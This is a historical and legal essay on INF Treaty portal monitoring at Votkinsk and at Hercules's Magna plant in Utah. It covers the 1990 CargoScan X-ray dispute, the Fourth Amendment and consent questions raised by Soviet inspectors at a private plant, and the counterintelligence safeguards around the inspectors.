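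OSIA was responsible for both sites, and Lajoie said it was useful to influence both directly because reciprocity played such a large part in the treaty. The two sites developed closely in parallel. The host country built permanent housing at each, and the Americans moved into theirs in early April 1989, about two weeks before the Soviets moved into new apartments in West Jordan. The Soviets' complex had a swimming pool and a tennis court, while the Americans had three dormitories and a sauna.

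The 1989 memorandum turned much of this exchange into rules. Each team received two dedicated telephone lines to its embassy at the host's expense. Each could send its leader or a deputy to the embassy once a week, and patrols at both sites carried radios that worked on a single agreed frequency. The terms differed for outdoor lighting, which the United States paid for at both plants because the inspecting party had to supply it at Votkinsk and the inspected party had to supply it at Magna.

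The largest difference between the sites was CargoScan, the American X-ray machine at Votkinsk. The Soviets had agreed not to X-ray motors at Magna, but they could have cancelled that agreement and begun preparing their own machine if the Americans had used CargoScan to collect more information than the treaty allowed. American officials doubted in 1989 that the Soviets would ever do so. Still, the Americans had to consider that they might later face in Utah any procedure they demanded at Votkinsk.

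### Two years of waiting for CargoScan

CargoScan did not exist when Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty, and building it took longer than the Americans had planned. Senator Jesse Helms, an opponent of the treaty, complained that the machine should have been at Votkinsk by December 1988, when the six-month period for setting up the permanent monitoring system ended. The memorandum later made clear that either side could install agreed equipment before or after that date, so the Americans had not lost their right to install CargoScan by being late.

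The Soviets also had to prepare the site and approve papers. They laid the foundations, built a rail spur and put up a shielding wall. They asked for extensive test results and documents about what the machine could detect. According to the Los Angeles Times, American officials privately called these requests reasonable because they were meant to ensure that the machine would detect no more than the treaty allowed.

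Questions like these went from the site to the two governments and then to the Special Verification Commission in Geneva, which had begun meeting in June 1988. The two portals were among its main topics for the next 18 months. The commission had no neutral chairman or judge, so the American and Soviet delegations had to agree, and it worked best on problems that both governments wanted to solve. Englund and Connell could report problems at the gate, and the diplomats could write rules to address them. The main result was the memorandum of 21 December 1989, which specified CargoScan down to the length of each X-ray pulse.

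By then the rest of the machine was in place. The Americans installed the X-ray source in January 1990, tested it and declared the system ready, but the Soviets had not yet agreed that it was.

### The missile held from 1 to 9 March

In late February 1990, Soviet officials at Votkinsk raised objections about the storage of images on magnetic tape, the procedures for operating the machine jointly, and X-ray safety. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered them point by point and cited the treaty and the memorandum as his authority to use the system. According to the Federation of American Scientists, which gives the fullest account of the dispute, the Soviets did not accept his response.

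On Thursday 1 March, the Soviets announced that a railcar carrying a missile would leave the plant. Peterson's inspectors looked it over and measured it by hand. Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, recalled in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015) that the lights failed briefly while they were squeezing along the canister. He stood in the dark, wondering whether the diplomats would find a compromise.

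Peterson then asked for an X-ray scan. The Soviets had to move the railcar to the machine for this, and they refused. According to Lifflander, the White House asked the Kremlin for a pause. The two sides agreed to put the railcar in the heated inspection building inside the American compound while senior officials in both capitals considered what to do.

It stayed there for eight days, and the Americans watched it constantly. The columnists Evans and Novak claimed in *The Washington Post* that Soviet guards had drawn pistols on unarmed American technicians. Lifflander, who was in the building, denied this in an account written 25 years later. He wrote that two soldiers with Kalashnikov rifles always accompanied a missile but never pointed the rifles at anyone. During the wait, he wrote, the soldiers laid their weapons on the floor while the Americans threw a foam football around.

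The delay was costing the factory money because its customer, the Soviet Defence Ministry, had said it would fine the plant for late deliveries. The Soviets told the Americans that the bill had reached $27,000 and asked them, half in jest, to help pay it.

On the evening of Friday 9 March, plant officials announced that they would immediately move the railcar out of the building and away from the American area. They also said they intended to ship more missiles without letting the Americans scan them. Peterson declared that the Soviets had denied the United States its treaty right to image the missile. He had the scene photographed, as the treaty allowed, and asked for the canister to be opened as one of the eight openings the Americans were allowed each year.

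The Soviets opened it. The inspectors shone flashlights along the missile, saw three stages, and concluded that it appeared to be an SS-25. Lifflander places the request before the Soviet demand to leave, while the official history puts the Soviet announcement first, but in both accounts the Americans looked inside before the missile left. It then left by rail without being scanned.

Two more railcars carrying missiles left later the same day. The inspectors measured them by hand and objected, but the Soviets did not let them use CargoScan. In all, three missiles left Votkinsk unscanned on 9 March, and the official history mentions the inspectors seeing inside only one of the canisters.

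### What each side argued, and what settled it

The Americans had the stronger case on their right to scan. The treaty allowed imaging equipment at the portal, and only ten weeks earlier the Soviet government had signed a memorandum with detailed rules for this machine. The memorandum listed magnetic-tape drives among the agreed equipment. It let missiles leave unscanned if the machine failed and the Americans could not repair it in time, but not if the Soviets were dissatisfied with the procedures.

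The Soviets argued that nobody could use the system until both sides had accepted it as ready. The memorandum gave this argument some support because it left several practical matters open. The two sides had three months after installation to finish testing two kinds of radiation detector for marking the edge of the X-rayed area. The Americans had installed the X-ray source in January, so this period was still running on 1 March. The two sides also had to agree on criteria for deciding whether the machine was working properly.

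Lifflander recalled two deeper worries, that the X-rays might affect the solid fuel and that they might reveal details of the missile's design. The worry about design is easier to understand, because the agreed limits on the image protected the missile only if the machine stayed within them, and tape could preserve anything it recorded by mistake. The danger to the fuel seems smaller. At the maximum strength and normal speed in the memorandum, any point on the near wall of the railcar would have received roughly 0.13 rad, less than a patient typically absorbs from a CT scan of the abdomen. But this calculation assumes that the machine worked as specified, and because the Soviets were responsible for a missile full of explosive propellant, they had reason to check that first.

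Secretary of State James Baker protested officially to Foreign Minister Shevardnadze. The two governments then agreed to send experts to Votkinsk, who arrived in the week after the missiles left. George Look, who represented the US Secretary of Defense on the Special Verification Commission, led the Americans. Lev Kokurin, the Soviet defence industry's representative for Votkinsk, led the Soviet delegation. The two delegations spent five days reviewing the machine and its procedures with Peterson, Connell and Anatoly Tomilov of the Soviet Ministry of Defence Industries.

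The experts agreed on "technical and operational steps that addressed Soviet concerns", according to the Federation of American Scientists text. In return, the Soviets accepted the system as operational. The changes did not reduce what the Americans could measure under the memorandum. By the end of March, American inspectors were scanning missiles leaving the plant.

Baker's protest showed that the Americans would not let the matter drop, but only the experts at the machine could answer questions about tape storage or radiation. The memorandum also made a quick settlement possible, because it allowed the two sides to adopt different procedures provisionally, if these achieved the same result, before the commission in Geneva formally approved them. The opened canister had also given Washington at least some evidence that the missile in dispute was legal.

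The two governments never asked a neutral body to decide who had been right. According to Lifflander, the Americans at first called the incident an "ambiguity" rather than a violation. By March 1993 their position had hardened. That month the US government sent Congress a treaty compliance report, which the Senate had demanded when it approved a later arms treaty. The report listed six Soviet violations of the INF Treaty, including the refusal to allow scanning, which it counted as lasting ten days. Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked for the Senate committee behind the demand, reviewed the list in *Presidential Report to the Congress* (2005). He judged that none of the six violations was militarily significant and attributed most of them to Soviet sloppiness and disagreements about procedure. His judgment seems right for CargoScan. Even if both of the unopened canisters had held SS-20s,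 the Soviet Union would have regained two of these missiles while it was destroying 654.

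## What obliged a private company to accept the inspectors

The Soviet government could order the Votkinsk plant to accept American inspectors because the state owned the plant. The United States had promised the Soviet Union a post at a plant owned by Hercules, a private company that had not signed the treaty. The treaty's duties fell on the two "Parties", meaning the two governments. If Hercules had refused to cooperate, the United States, rather than the company, could have been in breach of the treaty.

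The US Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", so a treaty can sometimes bind private companies directly. But *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution* (Stockton, Tanzman and Kellman, 1992), a study prepared for the Defense Nuclear Agency, explains that courts often cannot enforce a treaty until Congress has passed a law to carry it out. The study concerns a later treaty on chemical weapons, but much of its legal reasoning also applies to Magna. The INF Treaty set no duties for Hercules, so a court probably could not have ordered the company to fence its plant on the treaty's authority alone.

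### No published contract

The public record does not appear to show what required Hercules to accept the monitoring. The Federation of American Scientists copy of OSIA's history mentions planning between the federal government and private contractors, but no contract, statute or written agreement requiring this.

Hercules's obligation most likely came from a contract, or from an understanding based on the prospect of future contracts. Lieutenant Commander Szatkowski, OSIA's commander at Magna, had contract specialists on his small staff. Hercules also made motors for American missiles, so it had good reason to keep the Defense Department satisfied.

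A special statute is a less likely explanation. In the early 1990s Stockton and Carnahan, in *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution*, looked for ways Congress could open private plants to foreign inspectors. Both took as a model the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which a special court approves wiretaps in spying cases. They would probably not have needed a model from wiretapping law if an INF statute had already required private plants to admit inspectors.

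The dates also suggest that Hercules agreed to cooperate before anyone could have compelled it. Colonel Connell brought a Soviet delegation to see the plant in April 1988. By 1 June, when the treaty took effect, Hercules had already started work on the fence and the site was in the final stages of preparation.

### Who owned Plant No. 1

Ownership mattered because the government can open property it owns without a company's consent. The Constitution protects people against the federal government and gives that government no rights of its own, so, as Stockton points out, the United States can let foreign inspectors into federal plants without a warrant.

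One such plant, the Naval Industrial Reserve Ordnance Plant, is immediately north of Plant No. 1 and belongs to the US Navy. The Air Force built it to make third-stage motors for the Minuteman, an intercontinental missile. ATK Launch Systems, the present operator of the complex, described it in its *Part B Operation Plan* (2020), part of an application for a hazardous-waste permit. According to the plan, the company owns Plant No. 1 and part of Bacchus West, where it makes large motors, but leases most of Bacchus West from the Kennecott Corporation. The Utah Department of Environmental Quality's *Module I* (2008), a since-updated permit for Plant No. 1, also lists a private owner.

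These documents describe ownership long after 1988. But OSIA's history calls the monitored site "a private industrial plant", and nothing suggests that the government sold it to Hercules or a later owner after monitoring began. So Hercules very probably owned the land and buildings inside the fence. If the Soviets had monitored the Navy's plant instead, most of the constitutional difficulty would not have arisen.

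The Soviet post presumably stood on land that Hercules owned. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, so the government needed either Hercules's permission or a way to compensate the company. A lease would have been the obvious solution, though OSIA's history does not mention one.

### What Hercules did, and who paid

Szatkowski and his staff of four worked with the plant's managers and employees through the spring of 1988. Everyone at the plant, including senior managers, received training on the treaty and security precautions. The Soviets received diagrams of the fence line and the portal road, and photographs of the kinds of vehicles that would leave. Hercules also had to provide escorts from its staff for as long as the monitoring lasted.

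The US government paid for at least some of the construction. It built the portal road, and Szatkowski arranged the contracts for the Soviet warehouse and for paving the inspection area. The Soviet Union paid for its inspectors' housing. The fence is the largest item for which it is unclear who paid. The Federation of American Scientists text says only that Szatkowski "worked with" Hercules to start building it. There is no published figure for what Hercules spent on training, escorts and trucks that had to wait at the portal. The company may have recovered some of this through the prices of its defence contracts.

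A week before the inspectors were due, General Lajoie flew to Utah for a final review. He called the previous five months "hectic" and praised Hercules for its "cooperation", which the official history says came "after a difficult start". The history does not explain the difficulty. It names three American officials who met a Soviet planning delegation on its first visit in February, but nobody from Hercules. The company may have resented having so little say, or it may have struggled to prepare in half a year for something no American plant had done before.

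Another defence contractor, General Dynamics, had to let Soviet inspectors inside its Convair plant in San Diego. Missile production plants were exempt from such visits, so the inspectors were presumably there to check missile launchers. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets at Convair Plant Are Given Red Carpet Treatment* reports that Defense Department officials telephoned the company at 3:30 a.m. on 3 July 1988 to give it four hours' notice. A company official named Roos, who had already drawn up a plan for the visit, was at his desk soon after five. Roos greeted the Soviet team leader in the little Russian he knew, because the leader spoke no English and the American officer who met him spoke no Russian. General Dynamics evidently saw an advantage in being a good host, even though this inspection was more intrusive than anything at Magna.

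### A new owner in 1995

Hercules owned the plant for slightly more than half of the monitoring period. In March 1995 Alliant Techsystems, another defence company, bought Hercules Aerospace, including the Bacchus Works plant. Russian inspectors stayed there for six more years, according to the Deseret News.

The sale did not change the two governments' obligations, because the treaty gave the right to monitor a particular plant, whoever owned it. The company's obligation is harder to trace. If Hercules had accepted the monitoring in a contract, Alliant must have taken over that contract or made a new one. If Hercules had only been cooperating voluntarily, the government needed Alliant to cooperate too. Alliant knew about the monitoring when it bought the plant, since the inspectors' building had stood beside the portal road for more than six years.

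### When the government needs a warrant

The Fourth Amendment protects people and their property from unreasonable government searches. Officials usually need a warrant from a judge or magistrate, who must first find "probable cause", a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a violation.

Businesses have this protection too. In the 1970s a business owner named Barlow turned away a workplace safety inspector who had no warrant. A federal court ordered Barlow to let the inspector in, but he refused again and sued. A three-judge court ruled in his favour and the Secretary of Labor appealed, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Invalidates Warrantless Entry Under OSHA* (2011). In 1978 the Supreme Court also sided with Barlow, but it made warrants for such inspections easy to get. The government can get one of these administrative warrants without evidence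 against the particular business if it shows a magistrate that it chose the business under a neutral plan, such as one based on how many people work in each industry.

Officials need no warrant if the owner consents, or if they only look at what any passer-by could see. The Supreme Court has also allowed inspections without a warrant in closely regulated industries. The law authorizing those inspections must partly substitute for a warrant by giving owners notice to expect regular inspections and by limiting the inspectors' discretion.

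A treaty cannot remove these protections. After the Second World War, American military courts tried civilians who accompanied US forces abroad, under agreements with US allies. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957) and later cases, the Supreme Court held that such trials violated the right to a jury. By the same reasoning, the INF Treaty could not have authorised an unconstitutional search in Utah.

### Whether the Soviets counted as American officials

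The Fourth Amendment restricts the US government, and Soviet officers were not part of that government. Lawyers therefore disagreed about whether the amendment applied to foreign inspectors.

Koplow (1988), in *Arms Control Inspection*, argued that the Fourth Amendment limits which inspections the United States can agree to. In his view, many of the procedures under discussion were lawful, some needed a warrant, and others were barred by the Constitution. He wanted American negotiators to consider these limits before making promises to other countries. On the point about foreign officials, Carnahan quotes Koplow's answer that if American officials accompany foreign inspectors or help them in any way, the inspectors "would stand precisely in the shoes of United States officials".

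At Magna, American escorts were always present and confirmed the Soviets' measurements. American crews also built the road where the inspections took place. If Koplow was right, the Fourth Amendment applied to those inspections as it would to a search by American officials.

Carnahan replied in 1991 that American consent to a foreign inspection does not make it an American one. He relied mainly on cases about searches by foreign police, in which American courts had accepted the evidence even when US officials took part. In one case FBI agents supplied the information that led to the search and were present for some of it. In another, an American deputy sheriff interpreted for Mexican police. The courts made exceptions if the foreign police had behaved in a way that "shocks the conscience", or if the search was really a joint venture with American authorities.

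Carnahan thought that arms inspectors had an even better claim to independence than foreign police, because two police forces usually want to catch the same criminal, while a government under inspection wants the inspectors to find nothing. He proposed that the Fourth Amendment would not apply when American officials assisted an inspection, as long as the United States had neither instigated it nor turned it into a federal search.

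His argument is weaker for inspections on American soil. The Mexican police had their own government's authority to search in Mexico, but a Soviet officer could search in Utah only with authority from the United States. According to Stockton's study, the US government takes part in such inspections from the first visa to the last report, and would have to compel an owner who refused. The study found no American decision suggesting that the Constitution does not cover foreign officials who search Americans inside the United States.

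Even under Carnahan's own test, the inspections at Magna might have been open to challenge. The United States had probably offered the plant to the Soviets for inspection, so the company could have argued that its own government had instigated the inspections.

### Why Hercules was an easy case

The government never had to win this argument, because Hercules cooperated. Carnahan's review of the case law cites no lawsuit over Magna.

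Consent counts only if it is voluntary. Hercules depended on the government for orders, but the law gives the government considerable freedom to attach conditions to its contracts. In *Zap v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court held that a contractor who had agreed to let officials inspect his accounts had voluntarily given up his claim to privacy in the records of his government contracts. The Court later vacated the judgment on other grounds, but lower courts have applied the same principle to banks and pharmacies.

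Stockton calls it "a significant leap" from *Zap* to the idea that every government contractor must accept treaty inspectors. A contract condition must have a rational connection to the government's purpose. In *Parks v. Watson*, a city agreed to sell land to a developer only if he handed over his geothermal wells for free. The court rejected this because the wells had nothing to do with the sale. Requiring Hercules to let inspectors check for Pershing II motors would have been much more closely connected to a contract to make missile motors at the same plant.

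The inspectors' position outside the fence also helped, because anyone near the portal road could have watched trucks come out, so merely observing them was not a search. Stockton's study suggests that monitoring equipment at a plant's edge may be constitutional if it picks up only what is relevant to the treaty. The simple Soviet sensors at Magna came close to meeting this standard.

A passer-by could not look inside a truck, so the government still needed consent, or some substitute for it, to do so. Some of the trucks presumably belonged to suppliers and haulage firms, which had made no agreement with OSIA. The simplest solution was for Hercules to let these trucks into the plant only if their owners agreed to have them checked on the way out.

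It also mattered that Hercules employees were unlikely to go to prison because of what an inspector saw. Diplomats would have handled a suspicious crate at Magna. The chemical weapons treaty, however, requires member countries to make violations a crime, so an inspection under it could produce evidence against the inspected plant's staff. Stockton recommended that American courts exclude such evidence from later prosecutions.

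Consent would not have protected Hercules if an inspector had stolen a trade secret. The inspectors had immunity from prosecution, so the company would probably have had to seek compensation from its own government. The Supreme Court had held in 1984 that trade secrets are property and that the government must pay for any it takes. But Carnahan warned that such a claim might fail, because the government could argue that the inspector, not the government, had taken the secret. He proposed a simple claims procedure for chemical plants, with the international inspection body sharing the cost. One of his models was a NATO arrangement under which the host government pays the victim when an ally's forces cause damage, then recovers 75 percent from that ally.

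### Consent first, then a warrant

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect on 29 April 1997, bans the production and possession of chemical weapons. Many of the ingredients have ordinary industrial uses, so its inspectors need access to private chemical plants. Carnahan expected thousands of American plants to face regular inspections, and thought inspectors might have reason to visit as many as 50,000 sites. Among so many owners, some would refuse, perhaps to hide an unrelated crime or simply because they opposed arms control.

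The convention has two main kinds of inspection. Routine inspections check what a country has declared about its chemical plants. A challenge inspection follows an accusation by another member country and can take place at an undeclared site.

The Justice Department's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996), a statement to a Senate subcommittee, explained how the Clinton administration would deal with owners who refused inspections. The administration expected most owners to consent, partly because the chemical industry supported the treaty. If the owner of a declared plant refused, the government would ask a judge for an administrative warrant. It would have to show that the plant was subject to that type of inspection and that officials had followed the proper procedure. The department argued that environmental and safety laws had already reduced chemical companies'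 expectation of privacy.

Gaining access to an undeclared site was harder, because its owner might have nothing to do with the chemical industry. The government might then need a criminal warrant, which requires evidence of a violation. Without enough evidence, the inspection could not go ahead. The Justice Department said that the United States would still be complying with the convention, which lets a country take its constitutional obligations into account when it grants access for a challenge inspection.

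Congress settled the matter in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which followed the administration's approach to routine inspections. Under 22 USC 6725, if the owner withholds consent, the government must obtain an administrative warrant and tell the judge what it knows about why the inspectors chose the site. The owner normally has no part in the hearing. For challenge inspections, the Act was stricter than the administration had proposed.

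| Inspection, if the owner refuses | Justice Department, 1996 | 1998 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, at a declared plant | Administrative warrant | Administrative warrant |
| Challenge, at a declared plant | Administrative warrant | Criminal warrant |
| Challenge, at an undeclared site | Probably a criminal warrant | Criminal warrant |

This warrant system would not have suited Magna very well. The administrative warrant that the Justice Department described had to state when the inspection would begin and end, and which areas and items the inspectors could examine. That works for a visit of a few days, but a judge might reasonably have hesitated to sign a warrant for 13 years of checks on every departing truck. Permanent monitoring depends much more on an owner who is willing to cooperate or has agreed to it in a contract.

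### The critics

Some critics rejected the legal basis for administrative warrants and searches of regulated industries. Pilon, of the libertarian Cato Institute, told a Senate subcommittee that the exception for closely regulated industries was "pernicious to the core". He argued that the Fourth Amendment requires a search to be justified by facts about the particular site, as judged by someone with no stake in the result, and that the government should not gain a right to search an industry by regulating it heavily. His objection to the Supreme Court's case law is serious, but it applies equally to domestic safety inspections and gives no special reason to reject foreign inspectors.

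Pilon's other main objection concerns foreign inspectors. Drawing on work by law professor John Yoo, he argued that only officials answerable to the American people may exercise federal power. International inspectors who search a plant under an American law do not meet this condition. Yoo suggested that Congress could solve the problem by requiring a federal judge to issue a warrant first. The 1998 Act largely did this for owners who refuse consent, which resolves much of the objection, although the inspectors are still foreign officials.

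Challenge inspections drew the most criticism because of their reach. The Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional*, testimony against the 1996 bill, stresses that they can extend to any location in a member country, and that many such places are privately owned. Hersey and Ventura (1998), in *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, predicted that the Justice Department would often be unable to show the probable cause needed for a warrant.

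The critics also attacked a provision in a 1997 bill that would have stopped judges from blocking an inspection in advance. Stockton's study had recommended such a ban, with compensation afterwards for owners who suffered a loss. Rotunda (2017) objected that supporters of the convention had recognised a constitutional problem and then tried to keep it out of the courts. This objection was strong because an owner needs a judge's help to prevent an unlawful search, even if money may later make up for a lost trade secret.

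Pilon thought the inspections would inevitably become less useful the more the United States did to make them constitutional. He overstated this for routine inspections, since the government can get an administrative warrant without evidence of wrongdoing. His case was stronger for challenge inspections, because an owner can keep inspectors out if the government lacks evidence, which is often what the inspectors were coming to find. Other countries can also invoke their own constitutions when the United States asks to inspect a site on their territory.

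## Protecting secrets while foreign inspectors lived nearby

In early 1988, while the Senate was considering the INF Treaty, Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah predicted that the Soviet inspectors would be trained intelligence agents, whereas the United States would send hired technicians. According to the Deseret News, he also worried about the defence companies within 31 miles (50 kilometres), the distance the inspectors could travel.

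Hatch sat on the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees American intelligence agencies. The committee held 15 closed hearings on the treaty, according to its *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (1989). Counterintelligence experts testified about the threat from Soviet inspectors in the United States and the threat to American inspectors in the Soviet Union. The committee had fresh reason to worry because the Soviets had planted surveillance equipment in the unfinished American embassy building in Moscow, which the committee had recently urged the State Department to demolish.

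FBI officials also worried about espionage by visiting Soviet delegations. In 1986 the United States had expelled 13 Soviet diplomats and cut the Soviet consulate in San Francisco from 41 people to 26, and the officials expected Soviet intelligence to look for other ways into the country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Increase in Espionage Feared* (November 1988). An unnamed official said, without giving evidence, that the ten Soviets who inspected the General Dynamics plant in San Diego would be "real" KGB agents, and some of the best. These officials were talking about California, not the team in Utah, which stayed far longer but never went inside a plant.

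Hatch was partly right about the Americans at Votkinsk. Most were Hughes employees, but the two colonels in charge had been military attachés in Moscow, a job that includes reporting on the host country's armed forces. OSIA's director, Lajoie, had also been an attaché there. He visited a Soviet missile test site as an inspector in August 1988, and recalled that as an attaché four years earlier he would have been in serious trouble for coming within 100 miles of it. Such officers were obvious candidates for either side because they knew the other country's language and weapons, so an intelligence background was weak evidence that an inspector had come to spy.

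### The Froot Loops plan

The United States had given up its demand to inspect any suspect site partly because it feared spying. The CIA's file *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988) includes a speech and press articles that explain the American reasoning, though the CIA withheld the deputy director's testimony when it released the file.

In a speech, Reagan's arms control adviser Paul Nitze said that only inspections anywhere and at any time, with no right of refusal, offered any hope of a guarantee against hidden missiles. But he thought giving Soviet inspectors the same right was against American interests. According to a New York Times article, intelligence experts, military officials and weapons developers had all argued against such inspections. The CIA's experts were probably among them, though the article does not mention the agency.

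In November 1987 Colonel Robert Linhard, a National Security Council aide, proposed a compromise that became known as the "Froot Loops plan". Either country could ask to inspect any site, but each would keep a secret list of places where it could refuse. In Linhard's example, the United States would open a Froot Loops cereal factory but not a sensitive intelligence site. Some American negotiators worried that the Soviets would list too many sites, and others worried that some American sites were too secret even to list. The Soviet negotiator Yuli Vorontsov dismissed the idea at once.

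The two countries settled for inspections at sites they had agreed on in advance. This made secrets much easier to protect, because Hercules knew months before the inspectors arrived which gate they would watch, and could train its employees in time.

### Who could come, and what they could bring

The Inspection Protocol, in the Federation of American Scientists copy, let the host country keep out people and equipment it did not trust. Each government proposed up to 200 people for portal monitoring, and the other had 20 days to reject any of them without giving a reason. The host could also have an inspector removed later if he broke the inspection rules, had ever committed a crime on its territory, or had ever been expelled by it. The United States could therefore have kept out any of the 13 diplomats it had expelled in 1986. But it could reject only the spies it knew about, and the FBI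 expected the Soviets to use junior officers whom American intelligence had not yet identified.

Whenever the Soviets brought equipment into the country, American officials examined it with the inspectors present. If an item could do something unrelated to the treaty, the Americans could hold it at the airport until the team went home. Customs officers also searched personal luggage. These checks made it harder to bring in listening devices. The Soviet consulate in San Francisco had rooftop receivers that, according to the Los Angeles Times, picked up telephone calls from as far away as Silicon Valley. A similar receiver beside the portal road might have picked up calls from Hercules.

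The original protocol required only that patrol radios comply with local limits on power and frequency, but the 1989 memorandum restricted them to a single frequency. The Americans could then presumably listen in and notice any unusual transmission.

If the inspectors wanted a picture of something at the plant, an escort took it with the inspectors' instant camera, which produced two identical prints. Each side kept one, so the Americans knew what the official photographs showed.

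### Readable data that nobody could forge

The Americans faced a harder problem at Votkinsk, where signals from their sensors travelled through Soviet territory. The Americans needed to know that nobody had altered the data. Encryption would have protected it, but the Soviets wanted to be sure that the signals contained nothing except information about treaty compliance.

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, had worked out a solution that the United States planned to propose. John A. Adam described it in a January 1988 Washington Post article that is also in the CIA file. The equipment would send the data unencrypted, with a short code added to show that the data was genuine.

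To produce the code, a computer splits the data into blocks of 64 binary digits. It encrypts the first block with a secret key, then compares the result with the second block digit by digit. It writes 0 where the digits match and 1 where they differ, and encrypts the new number with the same key. It continues in this way to the last block. In symbols,

C₁ = E(B₁), and then Cᵢ = E(Bᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁)

where B₁, B₂ and so on are the blocks of data, E is encryption with the secret key, and ⊕ is the digit-by-digit comparison. The last C is the code.

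If someone altered the data on the way, the Americans would get a different code when they repeated the calculation. The Soviets could read the data but could not forge a matching code without the key. They might still suspect that the code hid other information, so the Americans would periodically give them the keys to old messages to let them check that the codes were correct. The Inspection Protocol allowed inspectors at both portals to use "data authentication devices".

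The inspecting country had secrets to protect too. Adam noted that engineers could not put trade-secret technology into equipment that would be installed in the Soviet Union.

### Fifty kilometres, for leisure only

Hatch's figure of 31 miles was correct. The permitted area covered about 7,850 square kilometres, including Salt Lake City and the rest of the Bacchus Works. Under the Federation of American Scientists text, however, inspectors could travel there "solely as a leisure activity". They needed an escort's permission for each trip, and the escort could go with them. An inspector could ask to see a baseball game in the city, for example, but had no right to drive around photographing other defence plants.

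The United States had enough people to enforce these rules. Lajoie said that Magna had about as many American escorts as inspectors. The United States later relaxed the distance limit and let the inspectors visit all of Utah's national parks, and places on the way, with a government escort. The parks are in the south of the state, far outside the original area.

The ban on inspectors entering the plant protected Hercules most. The company could keep its machinery, fuel recipes and production methods out of sight without relying on escorts to watch where inspectors looked. But it could not hide everything. According to a Congressional Quarterly article in the CIA file, the Magna plant was making part of the Trident II, a new nuclear missile for American submarines. The truck checks and monthly reports gave Moscow the outside dimensions of the large motors and the number that left.

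The inspectors' duty of confidentiality gave Hercules little protection. They could not disclose what they learned without the express permission of the country that had sent them, even after their assignment ended. This might have stopped a former inspector from selling information about Hercules's motors to another company, but he could still share it with the Soviet government, which owned the factories that made Soviet missiles.

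### What the Americans could not search

The inspectors also received many of the privileges of diplomats. An annex to the Inspection Protocol gave them diplomatic immunity from American courts, which only the Soviet government could waive. Their living quarters and offices had the same protection as a diplomat's home, so the FBI could not search an inspector's apartment without consent. Their papers and correspondence were also protected. Lajoie stressed that inspectors were "not diplomats" and had somewhat fewer privileges, which is why customs officers could search their luggage, though presumably not read any papers inside.

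The team could also use the telephone lines and weekly visits to the Soviet embassy to pass information on. An inspector who learned a secret could write it down, keep it in his apartment and give it to his team leader to carry to Washington. The Americans had little chance of stopping him, so the useful safeguards were those that kept him from learning the secret, such as the fence and the escorts.

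If the United States thought an inspector had abused his privileges, the two governments would consult on whether he had and how to prevent a repeat. The United States could also demand his removal for breaking the inspection rules. A Soviet inspector caught spying would almost certainly have been sent home rather than imprisoned.

### Neighbours in West Jordan

Many people in Utah seemed more curious than afraid. Ahead of the inspectors' arrival, Time reported that the mining community of Magna was "unfazed" by the prospect. When they landed in July 1988, 13 schoolchildren met them with a welcome banner, and local children had folded 1,000 paper cranes for them as a symbol of peace, according to the Deseret News. The team leader, Colonel Samarin, told the Soviet newspaper Izvestiya that the reception was a "great ceremony".

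American officials offered two choices for permanent housing, and the Soviets picked a five-acre site in West Jordan. The complex cost $1.6 million, or about $53,000 for each of its 30 residents, and had a pool, a tennis court, a clubhouse, a spa and a jogging path. According to the Federation of American Scientists text, the Soviet team leaders received weekly construction reports and visited the site under escort.

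Each country built the housing for the other's inspectors and could have hidden microphones in the walls. Nothing suggests that either did, but the discovery of Soviet listening devices in the U.S. embassy building in Moscow gave the Americans at Votkinsk good reason not to discuss secrets in their dormitories.

Invitations for the inspectors went to OSIA's office in Magna, and the Soviet team leader decided which to accept. OSIA staff drove the inspectors to every event and stayed with them throughout. In July and August 1988 the inspectors spoke to service clubs, community groups and business organisations. They especially liked sports events. A photograph from the Federation of American Scientists shows them answering questions about life in the Soviet Union at the First Unitarian Church.

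OSIA did not allow visits to private homes, though people asked for them. The official history gives no reason, but an escort could probably watch a conversation more easily in a church hall than in a kitchen. The escorts had reason to watch who approached the inspectors as well as where the inspectors went, because a defence worker in Utah with secrets to sell now had Soviet officers living nearby. Most of the Americans in the espionage cases that the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence listed for 1987 and 1988 had volunteered their services to a foreign government, usually for money.

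Rotating inspectors also made it harder to build such relationships. Samarin expected his team to stay two or three months, and by 2001 inspectors were staying only four weeks at a time. But inspectors who returned could have renewed old contacts. Each rotation also gave Moscow a chance to send a specialist in whatever interested it at the time, provided the United States had accepted him as an inspector.

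The Americans at Votkinsk lived under tighter control, and even on approved outings they had to keep to the activity they had named. Even so, some relationships that began at the post led to marriage. According to The Moscow Times, the Soviet Defence Ministry had hired a group of young women with language degrees to work there, while most of the American inspectors were men. Counterintelligence officers might well have worried more about these relationships than about a talk to a club in Salt Lake City.

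### What the absence of a spy case proves

Neither OSIA's history of the monitoring nor the Deseret News's accounts of the inspectors' arrival and departure report any case of an inspector at Magna spying or stealing a trade secret. Shortly before the Russians left in 2001, Hatch told the newspaper that the monitoring had shown the importance of verification. His quoted comments did not mention his earlier warning.

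The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's list of espionage cases does not include an INF inspector either. It describes 15 cases involving Americans and three involving foreigners, none connected to Hercules. But the list ends in December 1988, when the Soviets had been in Utah for only six months.

Four years later, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence was still concerned that Russia or another country might use inspections as cover for spying. It gave this warning in *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance With the Start Treaty* (1992), a report on a later agreement to reduce long-range nuclear weapons. A Defense Department official told the committee that the government would apply what it had learned from the INF Treaty. Her examples included counterintelligence training for escorts, strict control of inspectors' contacts and movements, baggage searches, and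 mock inspections to find out what a site needed to protect. The published findings do not describe any spying by INF inspectors, but the committee also wrote a classified report of more than 160 pages.

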